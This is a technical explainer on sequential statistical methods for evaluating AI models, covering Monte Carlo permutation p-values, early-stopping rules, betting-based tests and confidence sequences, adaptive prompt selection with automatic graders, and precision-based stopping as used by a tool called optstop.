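Drawing thousands of random shuffles takes computing time, which an evaluator can reduce by stopping the shuffles early. Each shuffle randomly relabels outputs the evaluator already has, so this decision is separate from stopping the trials early, which reduces the number of model outputs collected. Papers on sequential permutation tests may be about either kind of stopping, and a guarantee for one doesn't cover the other.

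### Monte Carlo p-values

Suppose the evaluator has finished the trials and draws T random shuffles. An exceedance is a shuffle whose result is at least as large as the observed one. If there are E exceedances, the Monte Carlo p-value is

(1 + E)/(T + 1).

With 29 exceedances in 999 shuffles, for example, the p-value is (29 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 3%. The added 1 counts the real labelling as one of the shuffles. If the two models are identical, the observed gap is equally likely to have any rank among the T + 1 gaps (ignoring ties), where T is the number of shuffles. The number of exceedances is therefore equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to T. With 999 shuffles, the p-value is then 5% or lower exactly 5% of the time.

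Leaving out the 1 gives E/T, which looks more natural. It is an unbiased estimate of the true p-value, meaning the one that unlimited shuffling would give. But Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that a test based on E/T has a false positive rate of

(⌊Tα⌋ + 1)/(T + 1),

where α is alpha and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For an alpha of 5%, that is 9.5% with 20 shuffles, 5.9% with 100 and 5.1% with 1,000.

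The excess is small for one test with many shuffles, but it can produce many false positives across a large set of tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example, researchers test 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 of the p-values will be exactly zero, and these will stay significant under any correction for multiple testing.

The number of shuffles, T, should make (T + 1) × alpha a whole number, so 999 is better than 1,000. Cha, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* that extra shuffles can reduce power. With 19 shuffles and an alpha of 5%, the evaluator can reject the null hypothesis only if there are no exceedances. With 38 shuffles, rejection still requires no exceedances, which is harder to achieve. The loss of power is small at larger numbers of shuffles. Their formula implies that going from 999 to 1,000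 reduces power by at most 0.3 percentage points.

Random shuffles also make the decision partly random. Stoepker and Castro (2024), in *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values*, consider a dataset with a true p-value of 0.06. A test with 1,000 shuffles will wrongly put it below 0.05 about 7.8% of the time. The test is still valid, because its 5% guarantee is an average over all the datasets the evaluation could have produced. But rerunning the analysis with a different random seed may change the decision.

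The resampling risk is the chance of reaching a different decision from the one based on the true p-value. Some methods keep shuffling until this risk is small. *Detection of mean changes in partially observed functional data* (2025) points out that limiting this risk does not limit the false positive rate of the original test.

### Stopping after a set number of exceedances

In 1991, the statisticians Julian Besag and Peter Clifford proposed drawing shuffles until there have been h exceedances, with h chosen in advance. If this takes n shuffles, the p-value is h/n. Evaluators usually also set a maximum of T shuffles, and use the ordinary formula if they reach T before getting h exceedances.

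With h = 10 and a true p-value of 0.5, half the shuffles are exceedances on average, so the evaluator needs about 20 shuffles. A fixed plan might use 1,000 to reach the same conclusion that the result is not significant. At a true p-value of 0.05 the average is 200, and at 0.001 it would be 10,000 without a maximum number of shuffles.

The p-value is valid. It is 5% or lower only if the tenth exceedance takes at least 200 shuffles, which means the observed gap is among the ten largest of 200 gaps (itself and the first 199 shuffled ones). If the models are identical, the probability of this is 10/200, or 5%.

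*CircaFMM* (2026), a method for finding daily rhythms in gene activity, applies the rule to bootstrap samples because each sample requires refitting a model. It puts the final counts into the ordinary formula, (h + 1)/(n + 1), which gives a slightly larger value than h/n.

Besag and Clifford's p-value is valid only if the evaluator follows their stopping rule, which saves shuffles mainly when the result is weak. If the observed gap is very large, few shuffles produce one as large, so the evaluator keeps shuffling up to the maximum.

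### Betting on the next shuffle

In *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting*, Fischer and Ramdas (2024) developed a test that can stop early in either direction. In this test, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets before each shuffle on whether the result will be an exceedance. The gambler then learns only whether the result was an exceedance, not the size of the observed or shuffled gaps.

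The odds have to be fair if the null hypothesis is true. In that case, the observed gap and the first shuffled gap are equally likely to be the larger, so the chance that the shuffled gap is larger (an exceedance) is 1/2. If the first five shuffles all give smaller gaps, the observed gap is the largest of six, and the chance that the next one exceeds it is 1/7. In general, if L of the first t − 1 shuffles were exceedances, the chance of another at shuffle t is (L + 1)/(t + 1).

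Let B(1) be the factor that multiplies the gambler's wealth after an exceedance, and B(0) the factor otherwise. The fairness constraint is

B(0) × (t − L)/(t + 1) + B(1) × (L + 1)/(t + 1) = 1.

This keeps the expected wealth at one dollar under the null hypothesis, whatever the gambler's strategy. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/alpha is then at most alpha, so an evaluator using an alpha of 5% can reject the null hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches $20. If one model is better, exceedances are rarer than the fair odds imply, so betting against them tends to make money.

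The most aggressive strategy bets all of its wealth against an exceedance on every shuffle. As long as no exceedance occurs, the wealth grows by factors of 2, 3/2, 4/3 and so on, reaching $20 after 19 shuffles. But a single exceedance reduces it to zero. With a true p-value of 0.01, which should be a clear rejection, the chance of an exceedance within 19 shuffles is about 17%.

A less risky method, the binomial strategy, bets as though the true p-value were a fixed number p. After T shuffles and ℓ exceedances, the wealth is T + 1 times the binomial probability of ℓ successes in T tries with success probability p. For an alpha of 5%, Fischer and Ramdas recommend p = 1/55.

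The binomial mixture strategy doesn't pick a single p. It splits the dollar evenly over all values from 0 to a limit c, and the total wealth is

P(X > ℓ)/c,

where X is the number of successes in T + 1 tries, each with probability c. This can never exceed 1/c, so c has to be below alpha for the wealth to reach 1/alpha. If there are no exceedances, the test rejects at the 5% level after 39 shuffles with c = 0.04 and after 77 with c = 0.049. The higher limit is slower, but it covers more close cases, because the test is certain to reject eventually whenever the true p-value is below c.

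Fischer and Ramdas also suggest stopping without a rejection when the wealth falls below alpha. Under the null hypothesis, the chance of recovering to 1/alpha is then less than alpha squared, or 0.25% for an alpha of 5%. With c = 0.045 and a true p-value of 0.5, the mixture strategy would stop after three or four shuffles on average. But an exceedance on the first shuffle reduces the wealth to c, which is already below alpha, so the test ends there. If the true p-value is 0.03, this loses 3% of the possible rejections.

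With pass-or-fail scores, many shuffles produce a gap exactly equal to the observed one. The evaluator can break these ties at random or count them all as exceedances. Counting them all is safe with the ordinary formula and the mixture strategy, though it loses some power. It isn't safe with the plain binomial strategy, because an exceedance can increase the wealth.

The gambler can change strategy partway through, but only for shuffles not yet drawn. Stoepker and Castro describe an analyst who plans 1,000 shuffles, sees no exceedances in the first 30 and is tempted to stop. Under the aggressive strategy, the wealth would be $31 and the p-value 1/31, or 3.2%. Under the original plan, the analyst has to assume that the other 970 shuffles would all have been exceedances, which gives a p-value of 971/1,001, or 97%. The analyst can't apply the aggressive strategy to the 30 shuffles already seen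 and report 3.2%.

### How many shuffles the bets save

Fischer and Ramdas simulated 2,000 comparisons of a treated and an untreated group, each with 1,000 observations and up to 1,000 shuffles. They set the Besag–Clifford rule to have the same power as an ordinary permutation test. The binomial and mixture strategies had only slightly less power and needed far fewer shuffles, especially when the effect was strong. At an alpha of 1%, the savings were smaller and the mixture strategy lost more power.

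A randomised last step recovered most of that loss. An analyst who stops with a wealth of W dollars rejects with probability W × alpha, so $16 gives an 80% chance of rejection at the 5% level. The guarantee holds only if the analyst draws the random number once, so Fischer and Ramdas advise having automated code do it so that nobody can draw again.

They also reanalysed a real trial in which 18 of 32 treated people and 5 of 21 controls had a successful outcome. Fisher's exact test, which needs no random shuffles, gives a p-value of 0.026. They ran each sequential method 1,000 times on the same data, without giving up early in the betting tests:

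| Method | Mean shuffles | Median shuffles | Runs that failed to reject at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial strategy | 85 | 53 | 0 |
| Binomial mixture | 147 | 97 | 0 |
| Besag–Clifford, h = 10 | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Besag–Clifford, h = 8 | 160 | 160 | 16 |

The betting tests did better on both counts because they could stop quickly in easy runs and continue in difficult ones.

Betting tests are less useful to someone who wants the p-value itself. The simplest p-value from a betting test is 1 divided by the highest wealth reached. With the mixture strategy, this p-value is never below c, so a test with c = 0.045 can establish significance at 5% but can't produce a p-value of 0.001, however large the gap. Stoepker and Castro criticise software that guarantees only the decision but prints an unstable p-value estimate beside it.

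### New trials need their own correction

A betting test allows any number of shuffles, but only of one fixed dataset. With unlimited shuffles, an evaluator learns exactly how unusual the current gap is among relabellings of the current scores, but this doesn't account for how often the evaluator has already checked the results.

Repeating an ordinary permutation test at the 5% level after each batch of prompts inflates false positives (see the previous section). Replacing each permutation test with a betting test at the same level leaves nearly all of this inflation, because each test is still another chance, of up to 5%, of a false positive.

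The evaluator also cannot carry wealth over from one look to the next. If the wealth is $12 when the shuffling stops, the evaluator can draw more shuffles of the same scores, but cannot add 100 prompts and continue from $12, because the earlier bets were about a different observed gap.

To stop both the trials and the shuffles early, the evaluator can divide alpha among the looks:

1. Before the first trial, fix the size of each look and give look k a share a_k of alpha, so that the shares add up to alpha.
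2. At look k, start a new betting test with one dollar, using all the scores so far and a shuffle that suits the design.
3. If the wealth reaches 1/a_k, reject the null hypothesis and end the evaluation. If the shuffling stops without a rejection, for whatever reason, run the next batch.

The false positive probabilities of the looks add up to at most alpha, as with the Haybittle–Peto rule. Fischer, Barry and Ramdas (2024) use similar reasoning in *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte-Carlo p-values* for many hypotheses tested together, and the same reasoning works equally well for several looks at one hypothesis.

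Splitting a 5% error rate across five looks, at 1% each, reduces power and requires more shuffling. The wealth then has to reach $100. With c set at 80% of each look's share, the mixture strategy needs 200 shuffles without an exceedance, compared with 39 for a single test at 5%. Pocock's rule would allow about 1.6% at every look because it accounts for the overlap between looks. Batchwise permutation boundaries also account for this overlap. An evaluator who wants to look at unplanned times needs a test that bets on new trials instead of shuffles.

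### When the saving matters

In most comparisons of two models, stopping the shuffling early saves little time. A computer can shuffle 2,000 stored scores 9,999 times in about a second, while collecting the scores may have taken hours of model calls, so stopping the trials early can save much more.

Ending the computation early is more worthwhile when the statistic is slow to compute. If every shuffle means refitting a mixed model that takes ten seconds, 10,000 shuffles take about 28 hours, and 20 shuffles take just over three minutes. Stoepker and Castro mention a statistic, used to find geographical clusters, that can take up to a week to compute. Shuffling can also require new model calls, for example if the statistic is a judge model's rating of how much two groups of transcripts differ.

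Testing many hypotheses also takes a lot of computation, because each one has to meet a stricter threshold and small p-values need many shuffles. If alpha is divided equally among M hypotheses, a fixed plan needs at least M/alpha − 1 shuffles for each. Comparing every pair of the 206 vision-language models discussed earlier would take 21,115 tests and, at an alpha of 5%, about 8.9 billion shuffles in total.

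Fischer and colleagues reduce this with a version of Besag and Clifford's rule that can stop at any time. After t shuffles with L exceedances, the rule counts all later shuffles as exceedances, which gives a p-value of h/(t + h − L). With h = 10 and no exceedances, the evaluator can reject at the 5% level after 190 shuffles and at the 1% level after 990. The evaluator doesn't need to know in advance which level will apply to which hypothesis.

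They tried several methods on brain-imaging data with more than 150,000 hypotheses, each shuffle of which had required refitting a model. The tests limited the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among all rejections, to 1%:

| Method | Hypotheses rejected | Average shuffles per hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation test | 62.8% | 1,000 |
| Besag–Clifford, stopping at any time | 62.7% | 411 |
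| Binomial mixture | 62.2% | 245 |
| Aggressive strategy | 61.9% | 138 |

On a dataset of 54,591 genes, the any-time Besag–Clifford method took three and a half minutes and rejected 56.9% of the null hypotheses. An ordinary permutation test took more than three and a half days and rejected 56.4%. A test based on a large-sample formula, which involves no shuffling, took two minutes and rejected 56.6%.

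Comparisons between models are usually correlated, since the same model appears in many pairs. Fischer and colleagues prove that stopping the shuffles early is safe with any correction that works under any correlation and never withdraws a rejection when p-values fall. Dividing alpha equally among the comparisons is one such correction. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which they used on the brain and gene data, needs further assumptions about how the p-values are related.

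## Tests that allow stopping after any trial

An evaluator who bets on new trials, instead of on shuffles of old ones, can check the test after every trial. Suppose a capability becomes worrying when a model solves more than 10% of certain tasks. The null hypothesis is that its success rate is at most 10%, and the evaluator suspects that the real rate is closer to 30%. Each trial uses a freshly drawn task.

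The gambler again starts with $1. Every success multiplies the gambler's wealth by 3, and every failure multiplies it by 7/9. If the true rate is exactly 10%, the expected multiplier is

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1,

so the bet is fair. If the true rate is lower, the gambler loses on average. At 5%, for example, the expected multiplier is 0.89.

Five successes in the first 14 trials bring the wealth to 3⁵ × (7/9)⁹, or about $25. With an alpha of 5%, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis at $20, as before. In terms of successes, the rule is:

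| Successes | Must come by trial |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 14 |
| 6 | 20 |
| 7 | 25 |
| 8 | 31 |

### Why the wealth rarely reaches $20

The gambler's wealth is an e-process, which means that if the null hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most $1 at any stopping time. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/alpha is then at most alpha, by Ville's inequality (1939).

To prove the 5% limit, suppose the null hypothesis is true and the gambler quits on reaching $20 or after n trials, whichever comes first. Quitting can't turn a fair or losing game into a winning one, so the expected final wealth is still at most $1. Let P be the probability of reaching $20. Wealth is never negative, so the expected final wealth is at least 20 × P. So 20 × P is at most 1, and P is at most 5%. This is true for any n, so the limit also applies to a gambler who never has to quit.

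In this example, if a model's success rate is exactly 10%, the wealth has about a 3% chance of ever reaching $20. That is less than the permitted 5% because the final success usually takes the wealth well past $20.

### Wald's test

The multipliers are likelihood ratios. A success is three times as likely at a rate of 30% as at 10%, and a failure is 0.7/0.9 = 7/9 times as likely. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, uses the running product of these ratios. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same product for audits in which testers choose prompts freely.

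Wald's test also has a lower limit, at which the evaluator stops and accepts the null hypothesis. If alpha is 5% and the evaluator tolerates a 20% chance of missing a model with a 30% success rate, Wald's approximate limits are 0.8/0.05 = 16 and 0.2/0.95 = 0.21. Seven failures in the first seven trials would end the evaluation. The upper limit is below 20 for the same reason that a binding futility rule permits a lower final threshold. An evaluator who might ignore the lower limit should therefore keep the upper one at 20.

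### How many trials the bet takes

Because the wealth is a product, its logarithm is a sum, and sums over many trials are easy to predict. If the true success rate is p, the logarithm grows on average by

g = p × ln 3 + (1 − p) × ln(7/9)

per trial. At 30%, g is 0.154, so the wealth typically grows by about 17% per trial. It has to grow by a factor of 20, which takes roughly ln 20/0.154, or about 20 trials. The exact average is about 22, again because the wealth usually overshoots. Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, cite a general theorem of this kind: under mild conditions, as alpha shrinks, the average number of trials divided by ln(1/alpha) approaches 1/g, where g is the growth rate of the best constant bet.

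At a true rate of 15%, the null hypothesis is still false, but g is −0.049. The wealth typically shrinks by about 5% per trial and has at most a 33% chance of ever reaching $20. The break-even rate, where g is zero, is 18.6% for this bet. Expected wealth still grows by 11% per trial at a true rate of 15%, but a few very lucky runs account for that average. A gambler who bets on 30% will therefore often lose money when the true rate is 15%, so low wealth is not evidence that the success rate is below 10%.

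A bet designed for a 15% success rate would multiply the wealth by 1.5 after a success and by 17/18 after a failure. The wealth eventually reaches the rejection threshold, but this takes about 245 trials because a model with a 15% success rate is hard to distinguish from one with a 10% rate.

### Bets that learn and bets that spread the risk

The evaluator usually doesn't know which rate to bet on. In a more general form, the bet multiplies the wealth by

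1 + λ(x − 0.1),

where x is the trial's score and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 20/9, this gives the multipliers 3 and 7/9. λ can be anything from 0 to 10, since a larger value could make the wealth negative. The gambler may change λ before every trial, using all the earlier scores, and the game remains fair because each bet is fixed before its own result. A simple strategy is to bet on the success rate observed so far, and to bet nothing when that rate is below 10%. The early bets will often be poor, so a learning strategy needs somewhat more trials than a correct guess would.

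The evaluator can also use a mixture, as with the bets on shuffles. With 50 cents on 15% and 50 cents on 30%, the total is always at least half of what the better strategy would have made with the whole dollar. The better strategy therefore has to make at most twice as much before the evaluation can stop, and that doubling takes about five more trials if the true rate is 30% and about 57 more if it is 15%. After five successes in 14 trials, this mixture is worth about $15, so the evaluation would continue.

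The evaluator has to fix the split in advance.

### From tests to confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives an interval after each trial, with a stated probability that every interval contains the true value. To build one, the evaluator runs a separate game against each candidate value between 0 and 1 and keeps the values whose games haven't reached $20. Running so many games doesn't inflate the error rate, because the intervals can miss the true value only if the game against that value reaches $20, which has a probability of at most 5%.

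The true value might be above or below v, so each game bets half its money in each direction. After scores x₁ to xₙ, the wealth is

½ × ∏(1 + λ⁺(xᵢ − v)) + ½ × ∏(1 − λ⁻(xᵢ − v)),

where ∏ means multiplying over all the trials. The two bet sizes, λ⁺ and λ⁻, have to stay below 1/v and 1/(1 − v), and can vary from trial to trial. This construction comes from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), by Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas. It works for any score with known upper and lower limits, including partial credit and a judge's rating out of ten.

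*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out that older intervals for bounded scores, based on Hoeffding's inequality, assume the largest possible variance. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, that assumption makes the interval more than twice as wide as the real variance requires. Betting intervals adapt to the variance, which is useful in red-teaming, where success rates are often low.

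For pass-or-fail scores, one simple choice is to spread each game's dollar evenly over all possible success rates. After five successes in 14 trials, this gives a 95% interval from 8% to 73%. An ordinary exact interval, valid only if the evaluator had planned 14 trials, runs from 13% to 65%. The wider interval still includes 10%, which the bet on 30% has already rejected, because money spread over every rate grows more slowly than money placed on a good guess.

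Software usually tests a grid of candidate values, spaced half a percentage point apart, for example, and the true value may lie between two of them. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, warn that their grid version is not in general a valid confidence sequence.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

When models A and B answer the same prompts, let D be B's score minus A's on a prompt, with both scores between 0 and 1. To test the null hypothesis that B is no better on average, the gambler multiplies the wealth by 1 + λD after each prompt, with λ between 0 and 1. To show that B is better by more than 0.02 on average, the gambler replaces D with D − 0.02 and keeps λ between 0 and 1/1.02.

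The guarantee depends only on the mean of D, so at any sample size betting avoids the extra false positives that permutation tests can give when two models have equal means but different distributions.

With pass-or-fail scores, prompts on which the models agree leave the wealth unchanged. If B wins 70% of the prompts on which they differ, the best λ is 0.4. A win then multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and a loss by 0.6, so the wealth reaches $20 after about 36 differing prompts, or about 180 prompts in total if the models differ on a fifth of them. A two-sided test starts with 50 cents on each model and needs about 45 differing prompts.

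In the earlier example, B won 18 of 25 differing prompts, which was enough to reject the null hypothesis in a two-sided permutation test with two planned looks. Here, 18 wins leave the two-sided gambler with about $6, which is too little to reject it, and B would need 20 wins.

### A finite benchmark

Evidence builds up faster if the benchmark has a fixed number of tasks and the evaluator draws them at random without replacement. Suppose it has 100 tasks, each with one fixed result, and the null hypothesis is that the model solves at most ten. If the model solves five of the first 14, then under the null hypothesis it can solve at most five of the other 86. Its chance of solving the next task is therefore at most 5.8%, down from 10% at the start, so the gambler can demand better odds.

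A gambler who bets on 30 solvable tasks and updates the odds after every draw has about $52 at this point instead of $25. An eleventh success would settle the question with certainty.

These bets concern only the model's fixed results on those 100 tasks, not a wider population of tasks or further runs of the same tasks.

### The price compared with planned looks

A betting test is stricter than a group sequential test because it must allow stopping after any trial, with no maximum number of trials. The table compares three designs for the original example, all with at least 80% power if the true rate is 30%. The design with three looks rejects the null hypothesis after four successes in nine trials, five in 17 or six in 25.

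| Design | Maximum trials | Average trials at 30% | Power at 30% | False positive rate at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single test, six successes needed | 25 | 25 | 81% | 3.3% |
| Three planned looks | 25 | 18 | 82% | 4.4% |
| Bet on 30%, stopped at trial 31 | 31 | 18 | 80% | 2.7% |

Both sequential designs need about the same number of trials on average, but the bet's maximum is about a quarter larger. In return, the evaluator can check at any time and can continue past trial 31 if more budget becomes available, which would invalidate the other two designs.

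Allowing a stop after any trial reduces sensitivity more when the evaluator has no good guess about the effect. In the opening comparison, with 1,000 prompts per model and success rates near 60%, O'Brien–Fleming thresholds with five looks required a final gap of 4.5 points, and Pocock thresholds required 5.3. A standard two-sided mixture for normal data, tuned to be narrowest at 1,000 prompts, requires about 6.6. If the team can keep to a schedule, planned looks are probably better for close comparisons.

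### Choosing informative prompts

Evaluators can try to reduce the number of trials these tests need by choosing prompts whose results are hard to predict. Favoring those prompts would bias the score, but evaluators can correct the bias if every prompt has a known, nonzero probability of selection.

Suppose a cheap prediction exists for each of the N prompts in a benchmark. The evaluator draws one prompt with probability q, runs it, and estimates the benchmark score as

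average prediction + (actual score − predicted score)/(N × q).

In a benchmark of 1,000 prompts, uniform sampling gives each prompt a probability of 1/1,000. If the evaluator makes one prompt five times as likely to be drawn, its prediction error gets a fifth of the weight whenever that prompt is drawn. The estimate is correct on average even if the predictions are very inaccurate, and good predictions only reduce its variance.

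Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, predict each answer from the results of older models on the same questions. They tested the method on about 2,200 newer models, using MMLU-Pro, which has 12,000 questions, and a second collection with 9,500. When the older models' results were complete, uniform sampling needed four to five times as many questions to produce intervals as narrow, and the best competing method needed 1.8 to 2.4 times as many. On a new benchmark with no past results, uniform sampling needed at most 1.32 times as many.

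However, Wu and colleagues designed their interval for evaluations where the number of questions is fixed in advance, so it doesn't allow early stopping. Its coverage is also only approximate. They calculated that one simple interval with an exact guarantee would be ±157 percentage points after 1,200 questions, which is useless because scores can only range from 0 to 100%.

Hsu and Shekhar used the same kind of prediction to build confidence sequences, and found that uniform sampling can beat adaptive selection. They simulated benchmarks of 500 questions and counted how many a model had to answer before the interval narrowed to a target width of 5 to 15 points. No selection rule was best in every simulation, but betting with uniform sampling was competitive in all five main settings.

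One reason is that rare selections force the gambler to bet cautiously. If a question has a very small q and the prediction for it is wrong, dividing by N × q produces a huge swing in the estimate. The bet has to be small enough that no such swing could make the wealth negative. Hsu and Shekhar show that the largest safe bet against a candidate value m that is too low is

1/(m + 1/(N × h)),

where h is the smallest selection probability. For m = 0.8, this is 0.56 under uniform sampling. If some questions have only a twentieth of the uniform probability, which one of their rules permits, it falls to 0.05.

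The evidence is preliminary because each of the five settings had only eight simulated sets of answers, with two runs on each, and the method used the grid approximation described above. Ling and colleagues point out that adaptive selection makes evaluations slower, because each question can be chosen only after earlier results are in. They also note that it gives each model a different set of questions, which complicates comparisons.

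*CELEUS* (2026) reports better results for adaptive selection. It draws questions without replacement, predicts results with a smaller model, and favours questions on which the prediction is likely to be wrong. The experiments used three benchmarks and models such as Llama 3 70B, and stopped when a 95% confidence sequence was five points wide. These are the median numbers of labelled answers:

| Method | SST-2 (sentiment) | MMLU | AG News (topics) |
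|---|---|---|---|
| Standard betting, uniform sampling | 6,889 | 8,144 | 15,336 |
| *CELEUS* with uniform sampling and no predictions | 3,844 | 5,110 | 8,298 |
| Full *CELEUS* method | 3,156 | 3,242 | 5,840 |

The full method needed 54% to 62% fewer labels than standard betting, but the method in the second row, which has no adaptive selection, achieved most of that saving. Predictions and selection together saved a further 18% to 37%. The second row's gain looks too large to come from drawing without replacement alone, since the evaluations used well under a tenth of each benchmark, so the standard method may have been a weak baseline.

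The method requires fewer labels but no fewer model runs, because it needs the model's answers to the whole benchmark before it starts. It therefore helps when human grading is expensive, but it doesn't reduce the cost of generating answers.

For claims about new questions, *CELEUS* widens the interval by an amount that depends only on the size of the benchmark. This adds 0.6 points on each side for SST-2, which has 68,221 items. With 1,000 items it would add 4.7 points on each side, so the interval could never be as narrow as five points in total, even if the evaluator labelled every item. Reaching that width takes at least about 3,500 items.

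*Cer-Eval* (2025) also selects test questions one after another until the estimate is precise enough. Its practical version groups the questions using the same results that it then uses to calculate the interval, which can make the interval miss the true value too often. In a simulation that *CELEUS* designed to expose this problem, the 95% interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the betting methods.

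### Adding automatic grades

A language model that grades answers is cheap but may be biased, while human grades are accurate but expensive. The evaluator can combine them with the same kind of correction. For each answer that a human grades, the estimate of the error rate is

average automatic grade on r other answers + (human grade − automatic grade on this answer),

where each grade is a loss between 0 and 1. If the automatic grader is too harsh by the same amount everywhere, the second part cancels the bias. The estimate is correct on average as long as the answers graded only by the model come from the same population as those graded by humans.

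If the automatic grades are noisy, an evaluation that combines them with human grades can still need more human grades than one that uses human grades alone. The combined estimate can range from −1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, so the gambler has to make smaller bets. To show that an error rate is below 10%, for example, the largest allowed bet falls from about 1.11 to 0.53.

Park and colleagues handle this with a mixture method called R-AutoEval+. It multiplies the automatic grades by a factor ρ, where 0 ignores them and 1 uses them fully. The gambler splits the starting dollar between several values of ρ, and the money on the values that suit the grader grows fastest. In a simulation with a true error rate of 10% and a limit of 12%, most of the money ended up near ρ = 0.9 when the grader was right 99% of the time, near 0.5 when it was right 90% of the time, and near 0 when it was right 70% of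 the time.

They then used R-AutoEval+ to find the smallest compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B that lost at most 10% of the original's performance on trivia questions, with at most a 10% chance of approving a version that lost more. The test's loss was the performance gap between the compressed and original versions, so this was a form of paired comparison. With 100 to 300 human-labelled examples and an accurate automatic grader, R-AutoEval+ found smaller acceptable models than tests that used human labels alone or relied fully on the grader. With a poor grader, it did about as well as the test that used human labels alone.

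Park and colleagues also applied the method to choosing prompts and to deciding how much reasoning a model should do. It controls false approvals at any sample size. The guarantee that automatic grades won't increase the number of human labels needed is weaker, because it holds only when the allowed error rate is small enough.

### What the bet still assumes

The null hypothesis has to hold for each trial given all earlier results, not only on average across trials. In the main example, the chance of success on trial 15 must be at most 10%, whatever the first 14 results were.

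Repeated runs of the same prompt can break this condition. Suppose a model always solves a tenth of the tasks in a population and never solves the rest. The evaluator runs each task five times and bets on every run. If the first task is solvable, the wealth reaches $27 after three runs. If only the second task is solvable, the wealth passes $20 on that task's fourth run. The false positive rate is therefore 19% after two tasks. The evaluator can prevent this by averaging each task's five scores and making one bet per task.

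When an evaluation runs many trials at once, the order in which results arrive can bias the test. If successful runs finish in two minutes and failures run until a one-hour timeout, the first results will nearly all be successes, and a gambler who bets in order of arrival can pass $20 almost immediately. The evaluator should fix the order before starting the runs and wait for each result in turn, even if later ones are ready.

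## Stopping when an estimate is precise enough

Betting tests stop when the evidence against a null hypothesis is strong. But an evaluator often has no hypothesis to test and only wants to estimate a model's success rate to within a few percentage points. The natural rule is then to stop when the interval around the score is narrow enough, whatever the score is.

### Why stopping on width is usually safe

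If the scores follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation σ, a 95% confidence interval after n trials extends 1.96σ/√n on each side of the average. This width doesn't depend on the scores, so an evaluator who wants a half-width of d can calculate beforehand that it will take (1.96σ/d)² trials. Because the sample size is fixed in advance, an ordinary test at the end keeps its false positive rate.

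Evaluators usually have to estimate σ from the same trials. With normal scores, the sample average and the sample standard deviation are independent, so stopping based on the standard deviation doesn't bias the average. However, the final interval is slightly too narrow if the evaluation stops because the scores happen to look less variable than they are. When they look more variable than they are, the evaluation continues and the estimate of σ can improve.

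*Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments* (Nordin and Schultzberg, 2024) proves that this error disappears as the target width shrinks, even if the scores aren't normally distributed. In the paper's simulations, 90% intervals generally contained the true difference slightly less than 90% of the time when the target was wide. Replacing the estimated variance with a cautious upper bound mostly fixed this. Confidence sequences avoided this shortfall, but they contained the true difference almost every time and needed much larger samples.

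The same idea works for comparisons. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, the evaluator stops when the standard error of the difference falls to the smallest difference worth detecting divided by 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84), and then runs one ordinary test. To detect the six-point difference in the opening example, the standard error must fall to 2.14 points, which takes about 1,000 prompts per model. The evaluator doesn't have to guess the variance in advance. Nordin and Schultzberg add that the evaluator can forecast the final sample size during the run and abandon the run if the forecast exceeds the budget, as long as that decision doesn't depend on the observed difference.

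### Why success rates are harder

With pass-or-fail scores, the width of the interval also depends on the estimated success rate. Suppose an evaluator uses the simple normal interval and requires at least ten trials before stopping, and the first ten all fail. The interval then has zero width, as it did for the 100 failed attacks in an earlier example, so the evaluator stops and reports a success rate of exactly 0%.

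A model with a true success rate of 5% fails ten times in a row with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The supposed 95% interval therefore misses the true rate at least that often.

An exact binomial interval after ten failures runs from 0 to 31%, so the evaluation would continue. But the width still depends on the score. If the target is a total width of 10 points, 36 straight failures are enough to stop, while a model that passes about half the time needs roughly 400 trials. A model with a true pass rate of 5% has a 16% chance of failing its first 36 trials. The interval then still includes 5%, but the reported score is zero. Low scores end the evaluation sooner than higher ones, so the average reported score is below the true 5%. For a model that nearly always succeeds, the bias is towards 100%.

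These biases cancel on average in a comparison of two identical models with equal numbers of prompts, but they remain in a single model's score.

### How optstop decides

AISI's optstop uses Bayesian intervals, which don't shrink to zero width after a few failures. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible success rates, and updates it with the data to give a posterior. A 97% credible interval, optstop's default, contains 97% of the posterior probability.

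optstop applies this at two levels. At the first, it stops repeating a single prompt once the interval for that prompt is narrow enough. After ten passes in ten runs, Pilditch's formula gives an interval about 25 percentage points wide, and narrowing it to 5 points would take almost 60 straight passes. With only ten repetitions planned, the target width for single prompts has to be fairly wide for early stopping to save any runs.

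The second level is a grouping, usually one model on one benchmark. For pass-or-fail scores, optstop assumes that the success rate θᵢ on prompt i satisfies

ln(θᵢ/(1 − θᵢ)) = μ + σzᵢ,

where μ reflects how well the model does on a typical prompt, σ is now how much prompts differ, and zᵢ is a standard normal variable. The prior for μ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, and the prior for σ is exponential with mean 1. This hierarchical model pulls the estimate for a prompt with few runs towards the estimates for the others. The grouping's score is the average of the θᵢ. When the credible interval for that average is narrower than the target, optstop ends the whole grouping, including prompts it hasn't tried yet.

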